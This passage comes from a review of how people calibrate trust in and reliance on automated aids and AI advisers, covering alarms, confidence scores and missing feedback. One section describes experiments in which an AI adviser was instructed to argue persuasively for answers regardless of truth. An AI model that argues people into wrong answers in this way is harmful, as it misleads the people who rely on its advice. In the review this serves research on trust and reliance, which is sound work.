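The last two rows are the *positive predictive value* and *negative predictive value*. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue that these values matter more for behaviour than a system's technical error rates, because they are what operators can learn from experience. An engineer who knows only that both assistants are "90% reliable" would have no reason to treat them differently, but one who knows these values would question the first assistant's "stop" recommendations and the second's "leave running" recommendations.

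Overall adherence can hide this difference. If the engineer ignores half of the first assistant's 300 "stop" recommendations and follows everything else, her adherence is 85%. If she follows all the second assistant's "stop" recommendations but overrides 150 of its 900 "leave running" recommendations, her adherence is also 85%.

Predictive values also depend on how common faults are. The alarm system in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues always detected 80% of the defective products and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. If about 5% of products are defective, only one in ten of its alarms is right. If about 82% are defective, nine in ten are right. An operator who responds to more alarms when defects are more common may therefore be responding correctly, even though the system is no better at detecting them.

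*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) shows that trust and behaviour can diverge in this way. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. The experimenters made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with either unreliable aid, but participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more, in the narrow sense, on the one prone to false alarms. The fall in trust alone was therefore not enough to predict which behaviour would suffer more.

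### False alarms affect both behaviours

If operators kept the two kinds of error fully separate, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only narrow reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a key if a hard-to-read gauge went outside a safe range. One group had no aid. The others heard a voice alert from an aid that was perfect, wrong 40% of the time through false alarms, or wrong 40% of the time through misses. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

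| Students agreed with | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silence | 92% | 82% |
| False alarms | 35% | None occurred |
| Missed failures | None occurred | 5% |

Misses did not reduce compliance. After a correct alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, which suggests that they checked the gauge before responding.

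False alarms also reduced narrow reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge when the aid was silent. Yet even then they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Because false alarms affected both behaviours, the two are only partly separate.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the spillover. Frequent alerts might have disrupted the tracking task by grabbing attention. Students might have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly. Or false alarms might have been so noticeable and annoying that students came to regard the whole aid as error-prone. Only the last explanation involves general trust, and it's unclear from the experiment which is right.

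Errors are much rarer in many real systems. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025), who also co-authored the drone study, describes the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments as unrealistically high. Operators who see an error only once a month may not learn which kind to expect, so their compliance and narrow reliance could be harder to tell apart.

### Responding to a share of the alarms

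Operators who literally followed advice in proportion to their trust would carry out 75% of the recommendations from a system they believed was right 75% of the time. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none.

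Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true lowers accuracy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones, as does following the assistant in proportion to its reliability. If 75% of alarms are true and someone responds to 75% of them at random, 62.5% of her decisions are right (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 75% if she responded to every alarm. The loss is the same if 25% are true and she responds to 25%, but she would then do best to ignore every alarm.

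The loss can be much greater when some mistakes are more expensive than others. Suppose an inspection costs $100, a missed fault costs $2,000, and 25 of an assistant's 100 "stop" recommendations are right. An engineer who follows them all spends $10,000 on inspections. One who follows 25 at random spends $2,500 on inspections but misses about 19 of the 25 faults, for a total cost of about $40,000.

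In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, matching was less common than the averages suggested. Fifty-six students did quality control in a simulated chemical plant while working on a second task. They could not check whether an alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. When half or fewer were true, average response rates roughly tracked the share of true alarms, as though people were matching. But many individuals were not:

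| Response to alarms in the second half | Groups with 10%, 30% or 50% true alarms | Groups with 70% or 90% true alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored at least 90% | 16 people | 0 |
| Mixed responses | 16 people | 5 people |
| Responded to at least 90% | 3 people | 16 people |

Of the 56 students, 35 used something close to an all-or-nothing strategy. Most of those with mixed responses did not exactly match their response rate to the share of true alarms, either. They tended to respond more often, for example to 66% of alarms when 50% were true.

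These differences cannot have come mainly from different beliefs about the system. The students practised for 100 trials with feedback, and their estimates of the system's hits and errors were usually close to the truth. The experimenters then told them the actual figures. With the same information, and presumably similar beliefs, some students still ignored nearly every alarm, some responded to about half, and others responded to them all.

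The students had a financial reason to avoid mixed responses. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, and points increased their pay. When 30% of alarms were true, ignoring them all would earn 80 points per 100 alarms. Students with mixed responses answered 47% of alarms on average, and choosing that many at random would earn about 5 points. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the second task. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to simply ignore alarms and responded to some as a compromise.

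Bliss and colleagues found far more matching than this. Whether people could check the alarms may explain some of the variation between experiments. According to Manzey and colleagues, a later review by Bliss found all-or-nothing responding in 0% to 12% of people when they could check, and in up to 52% when they could not.

### Workload, time and the price of checking

An operator who can check a recommendation has a third option besides trusting or ignoring it. When Manzey and colleagues let participants compare alarms with the underlying data in their second experiment, far fewer people ignored alarms. Making each check more laborious did not remove this benefit, but adding another task affected it. Checking takes time away from other work, which matters more when the operator is busy.

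Suppose the assistant recommends stopping ten pumps during a shift and is right about six. On a quiet shift, the engineer checks all ten and stops the six faulty ones, so her adherence is 60%. That equals the assistant's accuracy, as it would under probability matching, but she makes no mistakes. On a busy shift, she has time to check only two. If she follows the other eight recommendations unchecked, her adherence rises to about 92%. If she ignores them, it falls to about 12%. Her adherence changes in both cases, although her trust in the assistant has not.

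The students in the gauge experiment also seem to have checked the gauge themselves. They agreed with 93% of the false-alarm-prone aid's correct alarms and 35% of its false ones, or about 67% of all its alarms. That overall rate depended heavily on how well they could read the gauge, so it doesn't measure their trust alone.

People usually depend more on automation as their work gets harder, according to Patton's dissertation, although a few experiments found the opposite. The pattern is less clear in the few experiments that varied workload and also measured trust. Karpinsky and colleagues found that people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose, even though they trusted the automation less. Zhang and Yang found that people also looked less, but their trust stayed the same. In both cases, anyone who inferred trust from monitoring would have wrongly concluded that trust had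 risen.

How hard people think they are working may affect their use of automation more than the task difficulty an experimenter sets. Patton had participants detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In the next experiment, perceived workload predicted participants' use of the automation, as did changes in trust minus self-confidence. Bliss (1993) reports in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* that an alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed how often people responded.

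### Do well-calibrated operators perform better?

Designers try to calibrate trust mainly because they expect it to improve performance. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested this expectation by having people perform a task with an automated aid. People who judged the aid's reliability more accurately performed better, but calibration accounted for only a small part of the differences in performance.

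An operator can know how reliable an assistant is and still use its recommendations poorly. Suppose 75% of the assistant's "stop" recommendations are right, and neither of two operators can tell which. The first correctly believes that 75% are right and follows three in four at random, so she makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. The second wrongly believes that 95% are right and follows them all, so she makes the right decision 75% of the time. The second operator's over-trust would hurt her only if the assistant got so much worse that she should stop following it. For example, if only 40% of its "stop" recommendations were right, she would do better to ignore them all.

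Patton's dissertation suggests another reason to care about calibration. An operator who distrusts an aid may still depend on it because she has too much work to manage without it. She is likely to find the work more stressful, and she may keep checking the aid when she should be attending to other tasks, even though her adherence would look the same as that of a colleague who trusted the aid.

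## Can operators learn which recommendations to follow?

An operator can follow recommendations at a sensible overall rate and still follow the wrong ones. Suppose two engineers, Maya and Ruth, each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations from an assistant that is right 80 times. Both believe it is right 80% of the time, and both follow 80 recommendations. Maya rejects exactly the 20 that are wrong. Ruth rejects 20 at random, so on average she follows 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

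| | Maya | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | 80% | 80% |
| Right recommendations followed | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 100 | 68 |

The two engineers believe the assistant is equally reliable, are equally calibrated, and follow its recommendations equally often, so a manager who looked only at those figures could not tell them apart.

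Most people seem to be closer to Ruth. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgment, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not well. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. At these switching rates, people would be right in about 52% of them, less often than if they had always switched.

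Showing people explanations of the AI's advice did not consistently make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which nobody has to judge the advice. A person and an AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

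### Learning what stated confidence means

To do better than Ruth, an operator needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The operator might know, for example, that a particular pump always runs rough in winter. Many AI systems also give a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

Confidence scores can be accurate on average without helping an operator decide which recommendations to follow. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every recommendation, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use them to tell which 20% to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses the term *metacognitive sensitivity* for how well an AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

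People often accept these scores at face value. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy. The three groups adopted the AI's advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time, respectively, although its accuracy was the same and their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

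In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters then recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, and those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

*Learning to Trust* tested whether people can work out what an AI's confidence scores mean. It recruited 200 people online, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer for the most common colour and its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. They got immediate feedback and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related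 to its accuracy.

The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the meaning of its confidence scores varied:

| AI's confidence | When it was probably right | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Participants' accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

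People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn to use. Towards the end, 44% of participants who saw reversed scores were still right on no more than 60% of trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions.

The overall rate at which people accepted the AI's answers changed little as they learned. In the standard condition, they initially judged 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones to be right, accepting about 60% overall. By the end, they judged 90% and 18% to be right, accepting about 54% overall. Their accuracy rose by 24 percentage points, while their acceptance rate fell by only six.

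### A model with two kinds of trust

The researchers modelled this learning with two numbers for each person. Baseline trust, b, is how far she trusts the AI whatever its stated confidence, and confidence sensitivity, w, is how strongly her belief responds to that confidence. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability she gives to its being right, then

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

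Each logarithm is the *log odds* of a probability, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. On average, people began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. With these values, they thought the AI was 65% likely to be right when it stated 50% confidence, and 89% likely when it stated 90%.

After each outcome, both numbers change by an amount that depends on how surprised the person was:

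new b = old b + α × (outcome − v)

new w = old w + β × (outcome − v) × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

The outcome is 1 or 0, and α and β are learning rates, as in the delta rule, except that the rates may differ between right and wrong answers. The rule for w also depends on the AI's stated confidence. If the AI is wrong after stating 90% confidence, a person relies less on its stated confidence in future, but if it is wrong after stating 10%, she relies on it more, because the low confidence was justified.

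After 50 trials, w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every condition except the reversed one. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. As a result, people with the overconfident AI took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 13% chance of being right, while people with the underconfident AI took it to mean about a 92% chance.

Some people may have never mastered the reversed scores because they barely changed their confidence sensitivity, even though they revised their baseline trust about as quickly as successful learners did. In the model, their learning rate for sensitivity after a wrong answer was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for successful learners. They ended up ignoring the scores instead of interpreting them in reverse.

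The model's predictions matched 75% of people's judgments, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not compare it with simpler learning rules, so this figure does not show that people need exactly these two numbers. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because a perfect observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time from the confidence scores alone. Most real assistants give much weaker clues. Participants also only judged the AI's answers and did not have to weigh its advice against an opinion of their own, as an engineer would.

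### When confidence scores do not improve decisions

In an earlier experiment, people used confidence scores sensibly but gained nothing from them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and education. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw information about the AI's prediction, and chose which prediction to submit. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated.

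Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was high, especially above 80%. Those who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better trust calibration, although they measured people's choices, not their attitudes. The scores did not significantly improve final accuracy.

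Their explanation is that the AI's confidence was low on the same cases that people found hard. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants 65%, and participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. When participants rejected a low-confidence prediction, their own was no more likely to be right. When the AI's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already.

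Suppose the assistant is right about 90% of pumps when confident and 60% when unsure, with equal numbers of each. If the engineer's own judgment is right in 55% of the unsure cases, she should follow every recommendation, which gives 75% accuracy. Deciding the unsure cases herself would reduce that to 72.5%. But if she is right in 75% of them, deciding them herself would raise her accuracy to 82.5%. The assistant's confidence is equally informative in both situations, but it improves her decisions only if she knows something the assistant doesn't.

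In a later experiment, people did make better decisions when they saw calibrated uncertainty for each case than when they saw only the AI's predictions (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*). A second experiment found benefits with several ways of displaying the uncertainty.

Li and Steyvers varied the AI's metacognitive sensitivity in a task where 110 people had to find the most common colour of dots. They measured sensitivity as the probability that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one. With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, increasing its sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.99 raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. People also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99.

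The most common colour always had 150 dots and the others 100 each, so the AI's errors probably did not cluster on the animations that people found hardest. That would explain why people gained in this task but not in the income task. The best-scoring group was right 53% of the time unaided. If they had followed the AI whenever it was right and had still been right 53% of the time on the rest, they would have reached about 84%, so they achieved much but not all of the possible gain.

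People may also struggle when an AI's confidence conflicts with their own. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with 703 people in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. For one group, the experimenters showed extra red cards when red was less likely than the AI estimated, and extra black cards when red was more likely. At any given AI estimate, this group therefore tended to be more confident of red when it was less likely.

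People whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. *Alignment* here means that when the AI and the person are both more confident of red, red is at least as likely as when both are less confident. Adjusting the AI's scores for people's own confidence also helped, but only by about 2 points.

Alignment also reduces how much an operator has to learn. Suppose the engineer has four levels of confidence in her own judgment and the assistant has ten. If she treats every combination separately, she has 40 to learn about, and 50 outcomes would give her little more than one example of each. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs. Each one sets how confident the assistant must be, at a given level of her own confidence, before she accepts its view that a pump has a fault.

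*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves a general version of this. It measures *regret*, the total benefit a learner loses by not making the best decision every time. In the hardest cases, regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B. Algorithms that used alignment also learned faster on data from two experiments, except in one task. These results show how quickly an operator could learn, but the paper did not test whether people learn this way.

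Operators may also make little use of an assistant's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict when people switched to its answer in a question-answering task. By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes findings that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate.

### Separating two kinds of loss

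When an operator performs worse than she could, she may be following the assistant too often or too rarely, or she may be following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these by comparing her score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following her own first judgment.
- The *benchmark* is the highest score that a perfectly rational person could expect by choosing case by case with the available information.
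- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the highest score that such a person could expect if she had to follow the AI at the operator's actual rate.

The *reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and it comes from following recommendations at the wrong rate. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the operator's actual score, and it comes from following recommendations in the wrong cases. The researchers divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so a loss of 1 equals everything the operator could have gained by choosing case by case.

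The framework measures reliance only where the operator's first judgment differs from the AI's. To apply it to Maya and Ruth, suppose the 100 recommendations are taken from a longer record and both engineers initially disagreed with all of them. Always following the assistant gives a baseline of 80. Suppose also that the vibration readings contain enough information to identify every error, so the benchmark is 100. The table adds a third engineer, Ines, who follows every recommendation.

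| | Right decisions | Best possible at her rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth | 68 | 100 | 0 | 32 ÷ 20 = 1.6 |
| Ines | 80 | 80 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | 0 |

All of Ruth's loss comes from poor discrimination. She follows the assistant as often as Maya does, but on the wrong pumps. Her reliance loss is zero, but that does not mean she should keep following at that rate. Until she can spot the assistant's errors, she would do better to copy Ines.

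The diagnosis also depends on what information was available. Suppose nothing in the readings distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones. The benchmark is then 80, the same as the baseline, and anyone who follows 80% of the recommendations can expect only 68 right decisions. Ruth's 12-point shortfall is now entirely a reliance loss, although she has behaved in exactly the same way. (The researchers' ratios would be undefined here, because there is nothing to gain by choosing case by case.)

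Researchers therefore need a good estimate of how predictable an AI's errors are. In their main analyses, the researchers treated the experimental data as if they were the full truth about each case, which makes errors look more predictable than they are. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They suggested that the AI's explanations failed to improve performance because they led people to over-rely on it. A reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust in it would have barely helped.

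### Can one level of trust describe this learning?

A single level of trust cannot describe what people learned in the dots experiment with altered confidence scores. The AI was right half the time, so a perfectly calibrated operator who kept only one running estimate of the AI's accuracy would have settled at about 50%. With that estimate alone, she could have done no better than guess whether each answer was right, whereas participants judged the answers correctly 86% to 88% of the time in three of the four conditions. The counting rule and the delta rule have the same limitation when applied to the whole record.

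Overall trust ratings can also miss changes in behaviour, as in the photograph experiment. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found the same with forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Calibrating the forecasts was not enough to make people's decisions follow them more closely, but also adjusting the displayed probabilities for people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones was. People's stated trust was about the same with every method.

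A single level of trust may still be enough to describe an operator who can't tell cases apart, or who ignores the assistant's confidence as the unsuccessful learners did. For anyone else, the calibrated-trust account has to include separate beliefs about different kinds of recommendation. For example, an engineer could apply the counting rule separately to confident and unsure recommendations. What she learned about one kind might still affect her beliefs about the other, just as people carry beliefs from one task to the next.

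If the engineer holds separate beliefs about the assistant's accuracy when it is confident and when it is unsure, how often she follows it can change even when her trust does not. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time when confident and 50% when unsure, and she is right 70% of the time in both situations. She follows it when it is confident and otherwise decides for herself. In a month when it is confident about 80 of 100 pumps, she follows it 80 times. The next month, heavy rain disturbs the sensors and it is confident about only 50, so she follows it 50 times. Its overall accuracy falls from 86% to 72.5%, which is still above hers. A model that compared a single calibrated level of trust with her self-confidence would therefore predict that she follows every recommendation in both months.

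## What happens when operators cannot see whether the assistant was right?

An operator can learn from an assistant's record only if she finds out how its recommendations turned out. In most of the learning experiments, participants saw the right answer after every decision, but many operators don't get this feedback. The engineer in the water plant may never learn whether a pump she left running had a fault, and someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may never learn whether it was good.

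In some jobs, the operator never learns whether the assistant was right. In others, she learns this only for some recommendations, and her own decisions determine which ones.

### Five conversations, with and without the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw outcomes with people who did not. The researchers ran four experiments and publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They were right about half the time in the first two experiments. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, usually an AI system, and answered those questions again. The experimenters had told the AI which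 answer to argue for, whether or not it was right.

The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. A helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer, and the table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer.

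| Experiment | Last question | Saw right answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | One they were confident about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

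The assistant's record strongly affected whether participants followed its advice when they saw the right answer after each conversation, but made no detectable difference when they didn't. The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, so other differences between the groups could have explained this result. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to see the right answers or not.

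Only 97 students in Experiment 3 had conversations without feedback, so the 10-point gap between 38% and 48% could easily have arisen by chance and does not show that people prefer bad advice. The true difference could even favour the helpful assistant by about 10 points. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone switched, which left little room for any difference to appear.

Even with feedback, people in Experiment 1 learned less than they could have. After watching the assistant fail four times out of four, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40% to switch by chance, because people were so unsure of that question. In Experiment 3, where people were 95% confident on average, 21% switched to the unhelpful assistant's answer, which was not significantly above chance.

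Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, 25% switched after helpful messages and 6% after unhelpful ones, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Conversation made students more likely to switch overall, but they could learn from the assistant's track record without it.

### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the AI before it had any track record. In Experiment 4, over 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation came to agree with it. In Experiment 2, where nobody saw the right answers, the rate at which the AI persuaded people showed no systematic change over the first four conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than growing from successes.

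Jones and colleagues have weaker evidence that successes add little. In Experiment 4, the helpful AI persuaded over 90% of people in the last conversation, only slightly more than the 83% persuaded across all first conversations with the helpful or mixed AI. The difference could have been chance. But by design, the AI argued for the right answer in three quarters of those first conversations and only half of the last ones, so its case was often harder to make in the last ones. Jones and colleagues later made a fairer comparison, using only first conversations with the mixed AI, which was also right half the time. It persuaded 74% of people in those conversations, compared with 90% for the helpful AI in the last conversation. A good record may therefore have helped, although there was not much room for improvement.

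Experiment 4 also compared the AI with human advisers. Across all five conversations, people chose the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Having a perfect record instead of a mixed one raised the AI's success rate in the last conversation from 55% to 90%. It raised the human advisers' rate only from 45% to 51%, which was not a significant difference.

However, the human advisers were other participants, not experts. They had to defend whichever answer the experimenters assigned, and in 48% of conversations they had originally chosen a different one. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would weigh an AI's advice against a knowledgeable colleague's.

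### Doubts that did not change behaviour

Participants who got no feedback still noticed some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when participants disagreed with the assistant, they went with the helpful assistant's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful one's only 53%. They were confident about those questions and often kept their own answers when they were right. Yet rejecting some of the unhelpful assistant's answers did not make them warier of it, and in the last conversation they followed both assistants equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

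Their ratings also showed some doubt. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had been wrong, they gave the helpful one 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. With feedback, participants in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice on the last question. One possible explanation is that people weigh their trust in an adviser against their confidence in themselves. These participants had been only about 21% confident in their original answers to those questions, so even the advice of an assistant they distrusted could seem better than their own guess.

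People who saw outcomes also didn't learn why the assistant had failed. Participants in Experiment 1 thought it about equally likely that the unhelpful assistant had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In Lee and See's terms, they learned about the assistant's performance from its record, but not its purpose.

The experiments cover a narrow range of people and situations. Participants in the first three were undergraduates at one American university. The fourth recruited adults online, but all of them saw the right answers, so the evidence about missing feedback comes entirely from students. Participants weren't paid for correct answers. Each had five short conversations in one session, whereas an operator may use an assistant for months and learn some outcomes late or from colleagues. Few real assistants are wrong every time, and one that errs by accident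 might argue less persuasively than one instructed to win the argument.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

An operator who sees no outcomes can still see how often the assistant agrees with her. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people use this agreement to judge an assistant. In each case, online participants predicted whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, saw the assistant's prediction, and then made a final choice.

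In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 cases that an earlier group had felt confident about. The assistant agreed with that group's majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the condition, but it was right on 70% of them in every condition. Participants never learned whether they or the assistant had been right. They then judged ten harder cases, on which the assistant made the same predictions for everyone.

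The more the assistant had agreed with people on the first 20 cases, the more they followed its advice on the last ten, whether that advice was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate and competent. But the majority view was wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and the assistant that always agreed with it made all six mistakes. People relied least on the assistant that agreed least, even though it was right on all six and could have corrected them most often.

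Agreement is a fair guide to accuracy only when the operator is usually right herself and the assistant makes different mistakes. Suppose the engineer is right in a share s of yes-or-no decisions, the assistant is right in a share r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)

If she is right 80% of the time, she agrees with a 90%-accurate assistant on 74% of pumps and with a 60%-accurate one on 56%. If she treated agreement as accuracy, she would rate the better assistant 16 points too low and think the two were 18 points apart, when the real gap is 30. If she were right only half the time, she would agree with every assistant on half the pumps and could not tell them apart. An assistant that copied all her mistakes would agree with her every time, so she would prefer it to the 90%-accurate one.

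*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids whose errors resembled people's with aids whose errors did not. People were more likely to take good advice from the aids with human-like errors, but more likely to reject bad advice from the aids with less human-like errors. The experiments found no evidence that similarity helped people tell good advice from bad.

Lu and Yin told a new group of 466 people that the assistant had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases, but did not show them the outcome of any individual case. This figure affected how much people relied on the assistant, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a significant overall effect.

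A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the assistant. Confident disagreement lowered reliance only among people who had mostly agreed with it on cases they were confident about. If they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about, confident disagreement made no significant difference. These people also rated their own accuracy lower, which might explain why confident disagreement did not significantly lower their reliance. Lu and Yin based these results on 308 of the 402 participants. They left out people who had agreed with the assistant too often for a fair comparison, which could have affected the pattern.

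These results help to explain why the record had so little effect in the conversations without feedback. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had got two right and two wrong. A helpful assistant agreed with the two right answers and an unhelpful one with the two wrong answers, so both agreed twice and disagreed twice, and participants could not use agreement to tell them apart. In earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues cite, people could sometimes judge human advisers without feedback, partly through clues such as agreement. Agreement would be more informative to an experienced engineer who is usually right about her pumps than it was to these students.

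### Learning only when she acts

A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient had the disease, but if she decides against one, she may never know. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) built a mathematical model of an idealised person supervising a machine under these conditions. They did not test it on people.

For each case, the supervisor forms her own judgment and sees the machine's recommendation. She does not know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than hers. She combines the two, giving the machine more weight if she thinks it is probably better, and acts if the chance that action is needed is high enough. She learns whether the machine was right, and revises her belief about it, only if she acts.

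In the water plant example, suppose that 20% of the pumps the engineer and the assistant assess have faults, and that the assistant is one of two kinds.

| | Recommends stopping a faulty pump | Recommends stopping a healthy pump |
|---|---|---|
| Better assistant | 90% | 10% |
| Engineer on her own | 75% | 25% |
| Worse assistant | 60% | 40% |

An inspection costs a fifth as much as a missed fault, so she stops a pump if she thinks the chance of a fault is at least 20%. With these figures, whenever she and the assistant disagree, she should follow it if she thinks it is more likely to be the better kind, and follow her own judgment if she does not. (With other figures, there can be a middle range of belief in which she stops a pump only if both suspect a fault, or if either does.)

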